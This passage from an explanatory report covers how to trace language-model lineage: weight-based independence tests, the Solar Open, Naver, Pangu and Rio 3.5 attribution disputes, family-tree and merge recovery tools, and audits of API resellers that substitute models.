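None of these scores has an obvious threshold for calling two models related. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) instead calculates a p-value, the probability of seeing at least as much similarity if the two models had started from independent random weights.

The test relies on the order of a layer's hidden units being arbitrary. Suppose a layer has only four hidden units. The auditor pairs each unit in model A with the unit in model B that has the most similar weights, using every unit once. If B descends from A, each unit should pair with the unit in the same position. If the models are independent, all 24 possible pairings are equally likely, so the chance that all four positions match is 1 in 24. Llama 2 7B has 11,008 hidden units in each of its 32 layers, so even partial agreement would be very unlikely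 to arise by chance.

Zhu and colleagues measure the agreement with Spearman's rank correlation. For h units,

r = 1 − 6 × (d₁² + d₂² + … + d_h²) / (h × (h² − 1))

where each d is the difference between a unit's number and its partner's number. Perfect agreement gives r = 1, and independent models give a value near 0. They convert r to a p-value for each layer and then combine the layers.

A slower version works with any measure of similarity. The auditor randomly shuffles the hidden units of model A 99 times, adjusting the connections so that each copy computes exactly what the original does. Training was as likely to produce any of these copies as the original. If the original resembles model B more than all 99 copies do, the p-value is 1/100.

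The p-values depend on a few assumptions:

- The two models have the same architecture.
- The random starting weights do not favour any position.
- The training method treats all units alike, whatever their number. The usual methods do, but a developer could break this rule by, for example, setting a different learning rate for each numbered unit.

The last two assumptions need to hold for only one of the models. A developer that knows how it trained its own model can therefore test a rival's without trusting the rival's account. If the rival's model breaks the assumptions, the test may miss a real relationship, but false positives do not become more likely. This guarantee holds regardless of the training data, and membership inference has no equivalent.

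Zhu and colleagues tried the tests on 21 models with the Llama 7B architecture, or 210 pairs. For all 69 related pairs, the unit-matching tests gave p-values below 10⁻³⁰⁷. This held even for Llemma, which had hundreds of billions of tokens of further training. The tests also showed that Miqu-70B, a leaked model from the French company Mistral, was not independent of Llama 2 70B. Comparing the models' next-token predictions was much less reliable. By that measure, Llama 2 was closer to the first LLaMA, an unrelated model, than to its own descendant, Code Llama.

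The team also checked whether very similar training could cause a false positive. They trained two models with the same architecture on the same dataset, changing only the random starting weights and the order of the data. They ran four tests at each of four points in training, and the lowest of the 16 p-values was 0.027, which is unremarkable for that many tests.

For models with different architectures, the team developed a second test. It pairs up the two models' units twice, using two different sets of activations from the same layer, and checks whether the pairings agree. The result isn't guaranteed to be a valid p-value, but across 141 pairs of unrelated models it was spread almost evenly between 0 and 1, as p-values should be. The test can also compare models piece by piece, and it identified which layers of Llama 3.1 8B Meta had used to make the smaller Llama 3.2 3B.

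A tiny p-value makes coincidence very unlikely, but it does not show wrongdoing. Both models may descend legitimately from a third, or the licence may allow one to be built from the other.

### The Solar Open dispute

In January 2026 South Korea's government was about to judge five teams competing to build a national AI model, and the first evaluation would eliminate one of them. Each team had to develop its model "from scratch", so a model that reused pretrained weights would not qualify. KoreaTechDesk reported that the science ministry would look for technical evidence, such as random starting weights and a complete record of training.

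On 1 January Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the AI start-up Sionic AI, claimed that one of the entries, Solar Open 100B from the Korean company Upstage, was a copy. He said it derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. His main evidence was the similarity of the two models' LayerNorm weights, which, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he put at 96.8% in certain sections.

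LayerNorm weights are scaling factors. In both models, each layer has lists of 4,096 of them, which make some of the signals passing through the layer stronger and others weaker. Developers usually set them all to 1 at the start, and they mostly stay positive. This makes cosine similarity a poor way to compare them, as a small example shows. Suppose two models have only three factors each:

| | Factor 1 | Factor 2 | Factor 3 |
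|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Model B | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |

The patterns are exact opposites, since A's factors rise while B's fall. Yet the cosine is

(0.99 + 1.00 + 0.99) / (0.81 + 1.00 + 1.21) = 2.98 / 3.02 ≈ 0.99

The two lists have the same average, and that average is much larger than the differences within each list. The Pearson correlation subtracts the average first, which leaves (−0.1, 0, 0.1) for A and (0.1, 0, −0.1) for B. The same calculation now gives −0.02 / 0.02 = −1, so the patterns are exactly opposite.

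Upstage replied the next day with a public session in Seoul. Digital Today reported that about 70 people from industry and government attended and around 2,000 watched online. Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sung-hoon, showed training logs and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The model's error was high at first and fell gradually, as it should in a model that starts from random weights. Kim also pointed out that the LayerNorm weights of any two language models are likely to have high cosine similarity.

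Some of his other arguments were weaker. He said that Solar Open's tokenizer shared only about 80,000 of its 196,000 entries (41%) with GLM's, whereas related tokenizers usually share more than 70%. This suggests that Upstage built its own tokenizer, but a developer can replace a model's tokenizer and keep most of its weights.

Kim also said that the disputed weights made up only about 0.0004% of the model and that this showed the other 99.9996% was completely different. The first figure is about right, because 48 layers with two lists of 4,096 factors each make roughly 393,000 weights out of 100 billion. But this is only the share of the model that Ko had compared, so it does not show whether the rest matched. KoreaTechDesk added to the error by reporting that only 0.0004% of Solar's weights matched GLM's.

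Ko apologised on 3 January. He said he had gone public "before conducting further internal and cross-verification" because the model was under discussion at a national level. His company, Sionic AI, then published *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited*, a reanalysis with the comparisons that the original claim had lacked. The models compared included INTELLECT-3, which is a fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE, which is unrelated to the others.

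| Pair | Relationship | Cosine | Pearson correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM | Disputed | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| GLM and INTELLECT-3 | Parent and child | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi and Solar Open | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi and GLM | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar Open and GLM each had a higher cosine similarity to Phi than to each other. A single comparison with an unrelated model would have shown Ko that his figure was not evidence of shared ancestry. The Pearson correlation between Solar Open and GLM was no higher than that of any other unrelated pair.

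Sionic AI also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM. If Upstage had copied GLM's layers in order, each Solar Open layer would match the GLM layer with the same number much better than it matched the others. The average cosine similarity was 0.950 for layers with the same number and 0.940 for layers with different numbers. The Pearson correlation was about 0.01 in both cases.

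The reanalysis removes the evidence for copying, but it does not prove that Solar Open is original. Sionic AI said that LayerNorm weights alone could not establish whether Solar Open was derived from GLM, and recommended running HuRef and REEF on both models. Even if those tests found no similarity to GLM, Solar Open might still descend from a model that nobody had thought to compare. Upstage's logs and checkpoints are better evidence that training began from random weights, and only Upstage could have provided them.

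### Naver's vision encoder

A few days later, Naver, a second team in the competition, faced a similar accusation, and this time the measurements supported it. Naver (2025) had announced HyperCLOVA X SEED 32B Think, a model that processes images as well as text, on 29 December 2025. Users in developer forums compared its vision encoder, the component that turns images into data the language model can use, with the one in Alibaba's Qwen. According to The Korea Times' *National AI model project faces controversies over plagiarism claims* (2026), the two encoders had a cosine similarity above 99.5% and a Pearson correlation above 98.9%.

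A shared average can't explain the second figure, because the Pearson correlation subtracts the averages. Independent training would not produce such a close match, so the encoder's weights almost certainly came from Qwen. Naver Cloud, the subsidiary that led the project, acknowledged using open technology from outside the company.

After that, the dispute was mainly about whether a model counts as "from scratch" if its developer borrowed one component. The match covers only the encoder and doesn't show that Naver copied the language model, which makes up most of the system. *Naver speeds up defense AI push, flags data and procurement hurdles* (Chiang, 2026) later reported that Naver had fallen short in the national competition, though the encoder may not have been the reason. In June 2026 the company announced its own vision encoder, HyperCLOVA X CLIP, in *Seeing and hearing the field for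 ourselves* (Naver, 2026).

### Pangu and Qwen

The dispute over Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE is harder to judge. In July 2025 Yoon, Chun and colleagues, writing as the group Honest AGI, used their standard-deviation curves to argue that Huawei had built the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. Their paper lists six authors but no institutions, and other researchers have described the group as anonymous.

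The correlations between the two models' curves were 0.867 for the query matrices, 0.928 for key, 0.939 for value and 0.973 for output. They averaged 0.927, compared with 0.3 to 0.7 for most other pairs in the study. The curves for the feed-forward weights, which come after attention in each layer, were also very similar. The group suggested that Huawei had converted Qwen into a mixture of experts and then trained it further. If the group is right, the fingerprint survived the training on 13 trillion tokens described in Huawei's technical report.

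Bin Adil and Aamir (2026) report in *modelDNA*, a paper on a tool for tracing model lineage, that Huawei denied deriving Pangu from Qwen. They add that the analysis by the group alleging the derivation went offline, and that no neutral party could rerun it while the international press was covering the dispute.

Unlike Ko, Honest AGI compared its result with other pairs of models, but most of the models in its study belong to the Qwen family, where correlations ranged from 0.4 to 0.9. Some of the high correlations may come from similar training methods, which Huawei could have used without taking any weights. The study needed more unrelated models of about the same size and depth as Pangu and Qwen2.5-14B.

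Neighbouring layers also tend to have similar standard deviations, so a model with 48 layers provides fewer than 48 independent comparisons. Two smooth curves that both rise towards the last layer will correlate strongly whatever the cause. Pearson correlation doesn't prevent this, because it removes a shared average but not a shared trend.

The paper also claims much more than its evidence supports. It accuses Huawei of possible "fabrication in technical reporting" and says that the model's main contributors probably knew of the misconduct, but standard deviations cannot show what anyone knew. It is careless in places too, giving Pangu's training data as 13 trillion tokens in one passage and 15 trillion in another.

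The result is a good reason to investigate Pangu, but it does not establish that Huawei copied Qwen. Both models are open-weight, so other researchers could look for stronger evidence. Zhu and colleagues' second test would suit this case because it allows for different architectures and checks whether individual units in the two models correspond.

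## How are family trees and merged models recovered?

A fingerprint can show that two models are related, but not which came first or how many models came in between. Someone tracing an inherited backdoor needs to know the order. When there are hundreds of related models and few reliable model cards, the practical approach is to compare them all at once and look for the family tree that best fits the comparisons.

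### Building a tree from weights

In 2024 Horwitz and colleagues published MoTHer (short for Model Tree Heritage Recovery), which works from the weights alone.

1. It sorts the models into families by how close their weights are.
2. Within each family, it measures the distance between every two models, averaged over their layers. In a test tree of 21 models, this distance had a correlation of 0.99 with the number of steps between two models.
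3. It works out which model in each pair is older. Distance can't show this, because it is the same in both directions, so the team uses kurtosis, which measures how extreme the outliers among the weights are:

   kurtosis = mean of (w − μ)⁴ / (mean of (w − μ)²)²

Here w is a weight and μ is the average weight in the layer. The team found that kurtosis rises during pretraining and falls during fine-tuning, so a fine-tuned model should have lower kurtosis than its parent.
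4. It joins the models with a minimum directed spanning tree, which is the set of links with the smallest total value that gives every model except the original ancestor exactly one parent. A link's value is the distance between its two models, plus a penalty if the difference in kurtosis is in the wrong direction.

Suppose models A, B and C have kurtosis scores of 9, 7 and 6. The distance is 1.0 from A to B, 1.0 from B to C and 1.9 from A to C, and the penalty is 0.4. These are the four cheapest of the nine possible trees:

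| Tree | Distances | Penalties | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A → B → C | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| B → A and B → C | 2.0 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| C → B → A | 2.0 | 0.8 | 2.8 |
| A → B and A → C | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 |

MoTHer would pick the first tree, in which A is the grandparent of C.

Many people fine-tune with LoRA, which takes little compute because it leaves the original weights alone and adds a simple correction to each layer. For these models, MoTHer measures how complex the difference between two models is (its matrix rank) instead of its size. Using size lowered accuracy on one set of LoRA models from 100% to 78%.

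The researchers tested MoTHer on families they had trained themselves from five public image models, with 105 models in each set. A link counted as correct only if its direction was also right. Accuracy was 96% to 100% for LoRA models and 94% for fully fine-tuned ones. For a mixture of the two, the paper gives 90% in its text but 83% in its table. Accuracy was 79% on a deeper tree with 121 models and five generations. On five real versions of Stable Diffusion, MoTHer got three of the four links right.

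These tests assumed that every model had one parent. The team also gave the program the number of families and the type of training behind each model, either fine-tuning or broader, pretraining-like training. The type is not always obvious. Later versions of Stable Diffusion continued the training of earlier ones, which sounds like fine-tuning, but the team had to treat them as pretraining. An auditor who treated them as fine-tuning would have reversed the direction score.

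### Real repositories

MoTHer did much worse on ordinary uploads. In their 2025 atlas paper, Horwitz and colleagues tested it on three model families from Hugging Face, along with a new method designed for such collections.

| Family | Every model assigned to the most common parent | MoTHer | Atlas method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 15% | 33% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 25% | 19% | 80% |
| Stable Diffusion 2 | 37% | 51% | 85% |

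The new method still starts from weight distances, but it adds rules based on how people use the site:

- **Upload dates decide the direction.** Among more than 400,000 documented relationships, the parent had the earlier date in 99.73% of cases.
- **Quantised models have no children.** Quantisation stores the weights less precisely to save space. The result is so close to the original that distance can't show which of the two a third model came from. In practice, 99.41% of quantised models had no descendants. Without this rule, accuracy on the Llama family dropped from 80% to 37%.
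- **Exact duplicates have no children either.**
- **Chains and fans need different treatment.** Checkpoints from a single training run form a chain, each descending from the one before. Models that somebody trained from one parent with different settings form a fan. In a chain, models with similar weights also tend to have similar upload dates, so the program checks for that pattern before choosing a parent.

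The correct answers for this test came from documentation on Hugging Face, much of it written by uploaders. The accuracy figures therefore measure agreement with that documentation, and only for documented models. Undocumented models may be harder to place in a family tree. Upload dates are also weak evidence in a dispute. If someone publishes a copy of a private model before its developer releases the original, the rule will wrongly label the copy as the parent.

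### Tracing fine-tuning without the weights

A company that pays a contractor to fine-tune a model may get only API access to it, in which case the company can't calculate weight distances. Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues (2026), in *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference*, proposed a method for this situation that uses log-likelihood, which is the loss with its sign reversed. A higher log-likelihood means the model predicts a text better.

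Fine-tuning a model on mathematics problems raises its log-likelihood on those problems, and models later fine-tuned from it keep much of the gain. The auditor therefore takes each possible parent and child and calculates, for every task,

gain = average log-likelihood under the child − average log-likelihood under the candidate parent

If the candidate is the true parent, the child should have a large gain on the one task it was fine-tuned for and almost no change on the others. The score rewards this pattern:

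score = largest gain − the larger of (second-largest gain, size of the biggest drop)

Suppose someone fine-tuned a base model on mathematics, then fine-tuned the result on translation. The table shows invented scores for four candidate parents of the translation model.

| Candidate parent | Mathematics | Translation | Summaries | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mathematics model (true parent) | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
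| The base model | +0.6 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Another child of the base, trained on summaries | +0.6 | +0.5 | −0.4 | 0.1 |
| A child of the translation model, trained on summaries | 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

The program then finds the tree with the highest total score. The gains show which model came first, which output similarity can't show because it is the same in both directions.

The method works only if the service returns log-likelihoods for text that the auditor supplies, which many commercial services don't. The auditor also needs a complete list of the fine-tuning tasks, with examples of each (the team used 100), and access to every model in the tree. In its main tests, the team also assumed that the auditor knew the original base model.

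Ogawa and colleagues built 25 small trees of seven or nine models. With the actual training examples, the method identified the right parent 74% of the time. With similar examples that were not in the training data, this fell to 56%, only slightly better than the 51% from comparing the models' predictions. On trees grown from Llama 3.1 8B, it was right 23% of the time, less than the 33% from naming the base model as every model's parent. Comparing the distances between models' weights revealed every link in all of the trees, though not which model in each linked pair was the parent, so an auditor who can download the weights should use them.

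### Why merges break the tree

A merged model has several parents, so a program that builds a tree, where each model can have only one parent, has to drop at least one true parent. The atlas method allows several parents, but it takes them from the model card, because popular merging software usually lists them there. This doesn't work when the card is missing or leaves out a parent.

Horwitz and colleagues had already tried to identify a merged model's parents from its weights. They averaged pairs of unrelated image models in equal parts, fine-tuned the results, and used cosine similarity to identify both parents correctly every time. But the cosines did not show how much each parent contributed. One equal blend had a cosine of 0.976 with one parent and 0.192 with the other, probably because the first parent had larger weights.

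In July 2026 Bin Adil and Aamir showed how modelDNA, their lineage tool, could recover the proportions. Most merging methods calculate each new weight as a weighted sum, or something close to one. For two models A and B that share a base,

merge = c × base + a × A + b × B

The auditor knows all four sets of weights and needs to find a, b and c. This is hard even with millions of weights and only three unknowns, because A and B are fine-tuned from the base and all three models are nearly identical, often with cosine similarities above 0.99. Many different mixtures fit almost equally well, and Bin Adil and Aamir report that an ordinary regression produced noise.

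Their solution was to require the proportions to sum to one, so that c = 1 − a − b. Substituting this gives

merge = (1 − a − b) × base + a × A + b × B

and subtracting the base from both sides gives

merge − base = a × (A − base) + b × (B − base)

The regression now uses only what fine-tuning changed. Separate fine-tuning runs usually change the weights in nearly unrelated directions, which makes their contributions much easier to tell apart. If A and B had very similar fine-tuning, how much each contributed remains uncertain, and modelDNA gives a warning.

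The tool reads only 100 to 300 megabytes of a typical 15-gigabyte file, taking weights from the same positions in every model. This sample is enough because the merging formula applies to each weight separately.

Adding a second candidate parent nearly always improves the fit a little, even if the model isn't a merge. ModelDNA therefore measures how much of the error left by the best single parent a mixture removes. The figure is close to 100% for an exact merge, about 40% for a merge fine-tuned afterwards, and about 25% for an ordinary fine-tuned model with no second parent. The tool reports a merge only at 30% or above, which leaves only a small margin on either side.

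Bin Adil and Aamir checked the method on models whose makers had published the recipe. For NeuralPipe-7B, a blend of two models in proportions that change from layer to layer, the estimates followed the published curves with correlations of 0.999 for the attention weights and 0.970 for the feed-forward weights. Monarch-7B has three parents:

| Parent of Monarch-7B | Published share | Recovered share |
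|---|---|---|
| First | 0.36 | 0.371 |
| Second | 0.34 | 0.347 |
| Third | 0.30 | 0.291 |

These estimates are very close, but the tool labelled the result ambiguous because the mixture removed only 22% of the error. Monarch's makers had used a method that randomly discards some of each parent's changes, and two of the parents were very similar.

The results depend on which candidates the auditor supplies. When the list included Monarch-7B, the tool correctly attributed 100% of AlphaMonarch-7B, a model fine-tuned from it, to Monarch-7B. When the list had only more distant ancestors, the tool attributed 44% to one of them. It did not report a merge, but a careless reader could have mistaken the percentages for the proportions in which models were merged.

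### How far to trust modelDNA

ModelDNA also tries to identify the foundation model from which a suspect model descends. It combines several of the fingerprints used for comparing pairs, including cosine similarity and singular values, into a probability. Bin Adil and Aamir tested this on 15 models whose developers had documented their origins, with eight candidate ancestors. They excluded two from the scoring because they expected the tool to abstain on them. The tool ranked the right ancestor first for the other 13, and none of 107 unrelated pairs reached the 90% probability needed for a positive result.

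This is a good start, but the test is small. With zero errors in 107 pairs, the true false-positive rate could still be nearly 3%, and the pairs reuse the same few models. The test also provides little evidence about merges, because it included only one model with a merge in its ancestry. The tool identified that model's family but not the merge.

Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation worse than a missed link, so modelDNA returns the verdict "suggestive, not conclusive" for probabilities between 50% and 90%. The paper states that this range was empty, but the highest-scoring unrelated pair got 66%. Someone looking for evidence of copying might well quote "suggestive" and leave out "not conclusive".

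ModelDNA can also make a related model look independent. It returned "no match" for SOLAR-10.7B, which Upstage made by expanding a 32-layer model to 48 layers. The tool can't yet compare models with different numbers of layers. It reports the layer mismatch, but "unable to compare" would be a better verdict.

### The Rio 3.5 merge

In June 2026 IplanRIO, the city of Rio de Janeiro's IT company, released a model with 397 billion weights. The first model card, *Rio 3.5 Open 397B*, described the model as "Post-trained from Qwen 3.5 397B". In the acknowledgements, IplanRIO thanked Alibaba's Qwen team and the researchers behind a reasoning technique.

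On 14 June Nex-AGI, an AI lab in Shanghai, publicly disputed this account. According to Nex-AGI's *Rio de Janeiro's "homegrown" LLM appears to be a merge* (2026), the weights were a blend of about 60% Nex-N2-Pro, the lab's own model, and 40% Qwen, with no sign of further training. Nex-N2-Pro is itself a fine-tuned version of the same Qwen model, so the algebra is simple. If

Rio = a × Nex + (1 − a) × Qwen

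then

Rio − Qwen = a × (Nex − Qwen)

Suppose one weight is 0.2000 in Qwen, 0.2100 in Nex and 0.2058 in Rio. Then a = 0.0058 / 0.0100 = 0.58. This proves nothing by itself, since almost any three numbers give some value of a. But the same value should predict the other weights. If another weight is −0.5000 in Qwen and −0.5400 in Nex, it should be −0.5232 in Rio.

AkitaOnRails' *The Rio 3.5 LLM Controversy. Plagiarism?* (2026), a programmer's blog post, lists the values Nex-AGI reported. The last column is the cosine between Rio − Qwen and Nex − Qwen.

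| Part of the model | a | Cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts (parts that each process only some tokens) | 0.571 | 0.993 |
| Output layer | 0.574 | 0.991 |
| Attention | 0.585 | 0.986 |
| Linear-attention projections | 0.586 | 0.984 |

Subtracting Qwen's weights matters because Rio and Nex would have very similar weights even if each were a separate fine-tune of Qwen. A plain cosine would therefore have been as misleading as the one in the Solar Open dispute. If the two models had been fine-tuned separately, the cosine between their differences from Qwen should be close to zero. If IplanRIO had only fine-tuned Nex, a should be close to 1. Values of a near 0.58, with cosines above 0.98, are what a merge would produce.

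The fit leaves about 1% to 3% of the squared differences unexplained, and the value of a varies slightly between parts of the model. Rounding in the saved files might account for some of this, but a small amount of extra training is also possible. Nex-AGI also tested the model without the built-in instruction that its name was Rio. The model gave its name as Nex in 95 of 120 answers and never as Rio.

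IplanRIO soon conceded in a corrected card that the model was a merge of Nex-N2-Pro and Qwen, and said it had been trained further by distillation from a stronger model. It apologised for an "incorrect upload", saying it had published the merge instead of the final distilled version. *Prefeitura do Rio é acusada de cópia ao lançar modelo de IA* (Gonçalves, 2026) reported that the company blamed an operational failure during publication and said it had chosen merging because it was cheap.

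A wrong upload would explain why Nex-AGI found no sign of further training, but not why the first card omitted Nex, because the distilled version would also have descended from Nex. Gonçalves reported that IplanRIO attributed the missing credit to human error. In the corrected card, IplanRIO promised the right model "as soon as possible". Without that model, outsiders can't check whether IplanRIO did the distillation.

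Nex-AGI was an interested party, and its accusation brought its own model a lot of attention. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication. AkitaOnRails found the evidence strong but did not repeat the weight comparison. In *Rio 3.5 Open 397B GGUF*, a page offering a compressed version of the model, tarruda credited both parents but had not verified the proportions. IplanRIO's admission is the best confirmation that the model was a merge, but evidence for the exact recipe depends on Nex-AGI's figures. A replication may still be possible. IplanRIO had taken the original files offline by mid-June, according to a note on Hugging Face's *Rio-3.5-Open-397B GGUF Quants*, but other people had already downloaded them and published compressed copies.

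Both models have the Apache 2.0 licence, which allowed IplanRIO to merge them but requires anyone passing on the result to keep existing notices and include the licence. The first model card listed only the more permissive MIT licence, which AkitaOnRails thought might be a compliance problem as well as a discourtesy. The card also left out Nex-N2-Pro, which may have given Rio much of its programming ability. In AkitaOnRails's own programming test, Nex-N2-Pro scored 83 out of 100 and the original Qwen model scored 42.

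Nex-AGI faced a milder version of the same complaint. The model card for *Nex-N2-Pro* identifies Qwen as the base model, but a user on Hugging Face objected that the statement appeared two-thirds of the way down the page and that the site's family tree did not list the model as a fine-tune. Nex-AGI replied that it had never meant to overlook Qwen's contribution.

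## What do a model's answers reveal about its origin?

Comparing weights requires files that most commercial developers never release. Without those files, anyone tracing the model behind a chatbot or an API has only its answers and whatever technical data the service returns with them. Asking the model to identify itself is the least reliable method, although it is the obvious first step.

### Asking the model

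A model can't look up its own history. When a user asks for its name, it predicts a plausible reply, as it does for any question. The reply depends largely on the system prompt, instructions the operator places before the user's message. If the prompt begins "You are Aria, made by Acme", most models will say they are Aria, whatever their actual origin. This is why Nex-AGI left out Rio's built-in instruction when it asked the model its name.

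Without a system prompt, a model's answer about who made it comes from its training. The web contains many conversations copied from ChatGPT and Claude, and some developers deliberately train on other models' answers. A model trained on enough text containing "I'm Claude, made by Anthropic" may say the same about itself, even if another developer made it.

*Kimi Identifies Itself as Claude When Asked What It Is*, a post on a small technology site, describes a conversation in which Kimi, the assistant from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, answered "I'm Claude". DeepSeek's R1 had similarly called itself ChatGPT. Kimi's reply could mean that Moonshot was passing requests to Anthropic or that Kimi had picked up the phrase in training.

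A dispute over Reflection 70B in September 2024 involved somewhat better clues. Matt Shumer, head of the American start-up HyperWrite, had presented it as a fine-tuned Llama and the world's best open-weight model, but testers who downloaded the weights could not reproduce its scores. Users of a hosted version then reported that it sometimes called itself Claude, that the word "Claude" went missing from its replies, and that it seemed to use a different tokenizer from Llama's. Training on Claude's answers could explain the name, but it would not change the tokenizer. Sahil Chaudhary, whose company Glaive ran the hosted version, denied that another provider's model was behind it and said he was investigating why people had seen this behaviour. Nobody can now repeat the tests on the service as it was that week.

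Developers also test unreleased models in public under invented names. In March 2026 an anonymous model called Hunter Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models. It described itself as Chinese and gave May 2025 as its training cutoff, the same date DeepSeek's chatbot gave. Many developers concluded that it was DeepSeek's long-awaited V4. A week later Xiaomi, better known for phones, announced that Hunter Alpha was an early version of its MiMo-V2-Pro. The model's answers had been consistent with other Chinese developers as well as DeepSeek. At least one tester had already pointed out that its handling of tokens did not match DeepSeek's.

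### Accidental clues

Sometimes the best evidence is in the technical data sent with the answer. In March 2026 Cursor, an American company that makes a programming tool, launched a model called Composer 2 without mentioning a base model. A user inspecting the traffic from Cursor's service found the identifier "kimi-k2p5-rl-0317-s515-fast". Kimi K2.5 is Moonshot's open-weight model, and "rl" is the usual abbreviation for reinforcement learning, a type of further training.

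An identifier doesn't prove a model's origin, because an engineer could have left an old one in place. In this case, Cursor confirmed that it had started from Kimi K2.5. It said about three quarters of the computing power had gone into its own training, and a co-founder called the failure to credit Kimi a mistake. Moonshot said Cursor had used the model through an authorised commercial partnership, so the complaint was about disclosure rather than unlicensed use.

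A model's answers can also reveal its origin if they depend on data that only one developer had. In May 2024 three students, two of them at Stanford, released Llama3-V, a model that accepts images. Users noticed that it closely resembled MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company ModelBest. The MiniCPM team then tested both models on ancient Chinese characters written on bamboo slips. The team had scanned and labelled the slips itself and had not published the data, yet Llama3-V could read many of the characters and made many of the same mistakes as MiniCPM.

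Those answers could have come from training on MiniCPM's outputs, but the weights pointed to direct copying. The MiniCPM team ran the weights in its own code after only renaming some parts. Two of the students apologised and withdrew the model.

### Is the service running the model it names?

A company that offers Llama through an API may be running a quantised copy to save money, or a different model altogether. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) checks for this by comparing the distribution of the API's answers with that of the original model's. Comparing single answers isn't enough, because a model's output is partly random and can differ each time it is given the same question.

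The auditor sends the same prompts many times to the API and to a trusted copy of the model. The test then measures how well pairs of answers agree, by counting the positions at which both have the same character:

difference = average agreement within the trusted answers + average agreement within the API's answers − 2 × average agreement between the two sets

Suppose the prompt asks for a colour. The trusted model answers "red" 80% of the time and "blue" 20%, while the API gives each answer half the time. For simplicity, agreement is 1 if two answers match and 0 otherwise.

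- Two trusted answers match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.
- Two API answers match with probability 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50.
- One of each matches with probability 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.50.

The difference is 0.68 + 0.50 − 1.00 = 0.18. If both were the same model, it would be 0.68 + 0.68 − 1.36 = 0. With a limited number of answers, the difference is rarely zero even then, so the auditor pools the answers, splits them at random many times, and checks how often the random groups differ at least as much as the real ones. That fraction is the p-value, and the auditor sets the false-positive rate by choosing a threshold for it.

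The test used 25 prompts, with ten answers to each. At a 5% false-positive rate, its median detection rate was 77.4% for models that the team had quantised or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern in their output). It detected every swap to a different model, except for swaps between some Llama models, of which it detected about three quarters.

Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each one a Llama model offered by one company, in the summer of 2024. Eleven failed, meaning that the test could distinguish them from the weights Meta had released. Each test cost less than $1. Perplexity's endpoints failed every time, and its version of Llama 3 8B differed from the original about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. A failure doesn't prove that the company swapped the model, since quantisation or different settings can also cause one. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, one of the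 nine companies tested, and its endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose the connection and state that Together did not see the results before publication.

### The reseller audit

Buyers have more reason to worry when they don't know who the seller is. OpenAI does not offer its API in China, Russia and some other countries, so unofficial resellers sell access there. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) identified 17 such services, 15 of them run by individuals with no verifiable identity. They found that 187 research papers had used these services, including 116 that had passed peer review. If a reseller substitutes another model, papers that used the reseller report results for a model the researchers never used.

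The team audited three of the popular services between September and December 2025, with eight models at each, or 24 endpoints. The main test used LLMmap, a program that sends a fixed set of prompts and finds the closest match in a database of known models. Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a model other than the one advertised. Three more matched the advertised model, but poorly.

| Sold as | Closest match | Endpoints |
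|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | An earlier DeepSeek V3 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | 1 |

To check LLMmap's accuracy, the researchers set up six endpoints, three serving the advertised model and three serving a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of the tests on the endpoints serving the advertised model and missed the substitution in 5% of the tests on the others. Model equality testing, which they also used, wrongly flagged 4.67% and missed 18.67%.

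The 45.83% is the share of endpoints that failed a fingerprint test, and failing does not prove that an endpoint served a different model. Only four of the eleven endpoints matched another company's model. Two matched a larger and more expensive model than the one advertised, which a dishonest reseller would have no reason to supply.

The most striking result, that two endpoints advertised as GPT-5 were running the small model GLM-4-9B, is also doubtful. On AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems, these endpoints scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5, while Qwen2.5-7B, which is similar in size to GLM-4-9B, got 3.33%. A model that small could not score so close to GPT-5 on this test, although Zhang, Jiang and colleagues suggest that a substitute can perform about as well as the advertised model on standard tests. LLMmap probably misidentified the model.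 The endpoints still differed from the official GPT-5 in some way, since model equality testing could also distinguish their answers from the official ones.

A model can pass the fingerprint test and still perform poorly. Gemini 2.5 Flash matched at all three resellers, yet its accuracy on medical exam questions fell from 83.82% on Google's own service to about 37%. The team guesses that the resellers ran the real model but cut back its reasoning to save money. The team did not ask the resellers, because a warning might have led them to change what they served.

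### Is the model a descendant?

A fine-tuned model gives different answers from its parent, so it will fail an equality test even though the two are related. To detect the relationship, an auditor needs traits that survive fine-tuning. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, July 2026) looks for unusual mistakes, much as the MiniCPM team did with the bamboo slips.

Their method uses multiple-choice questions. Each model divides the possible questions into regions according to the option it picks, and the team found that descendants largely inherit these regions. Most questions are useless for the test, because any good model picks the right answer. Stemma therefore starts with 3,000 public exam questions and keeps those that meet four conditions:

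- The original model answers incorrectly.
- It sticks to the same answer when the options change places.
- It prefers that answer by a wide margin, so a little further training is unlikely to change it.
- An unrelated model rarely makes the same mistake.

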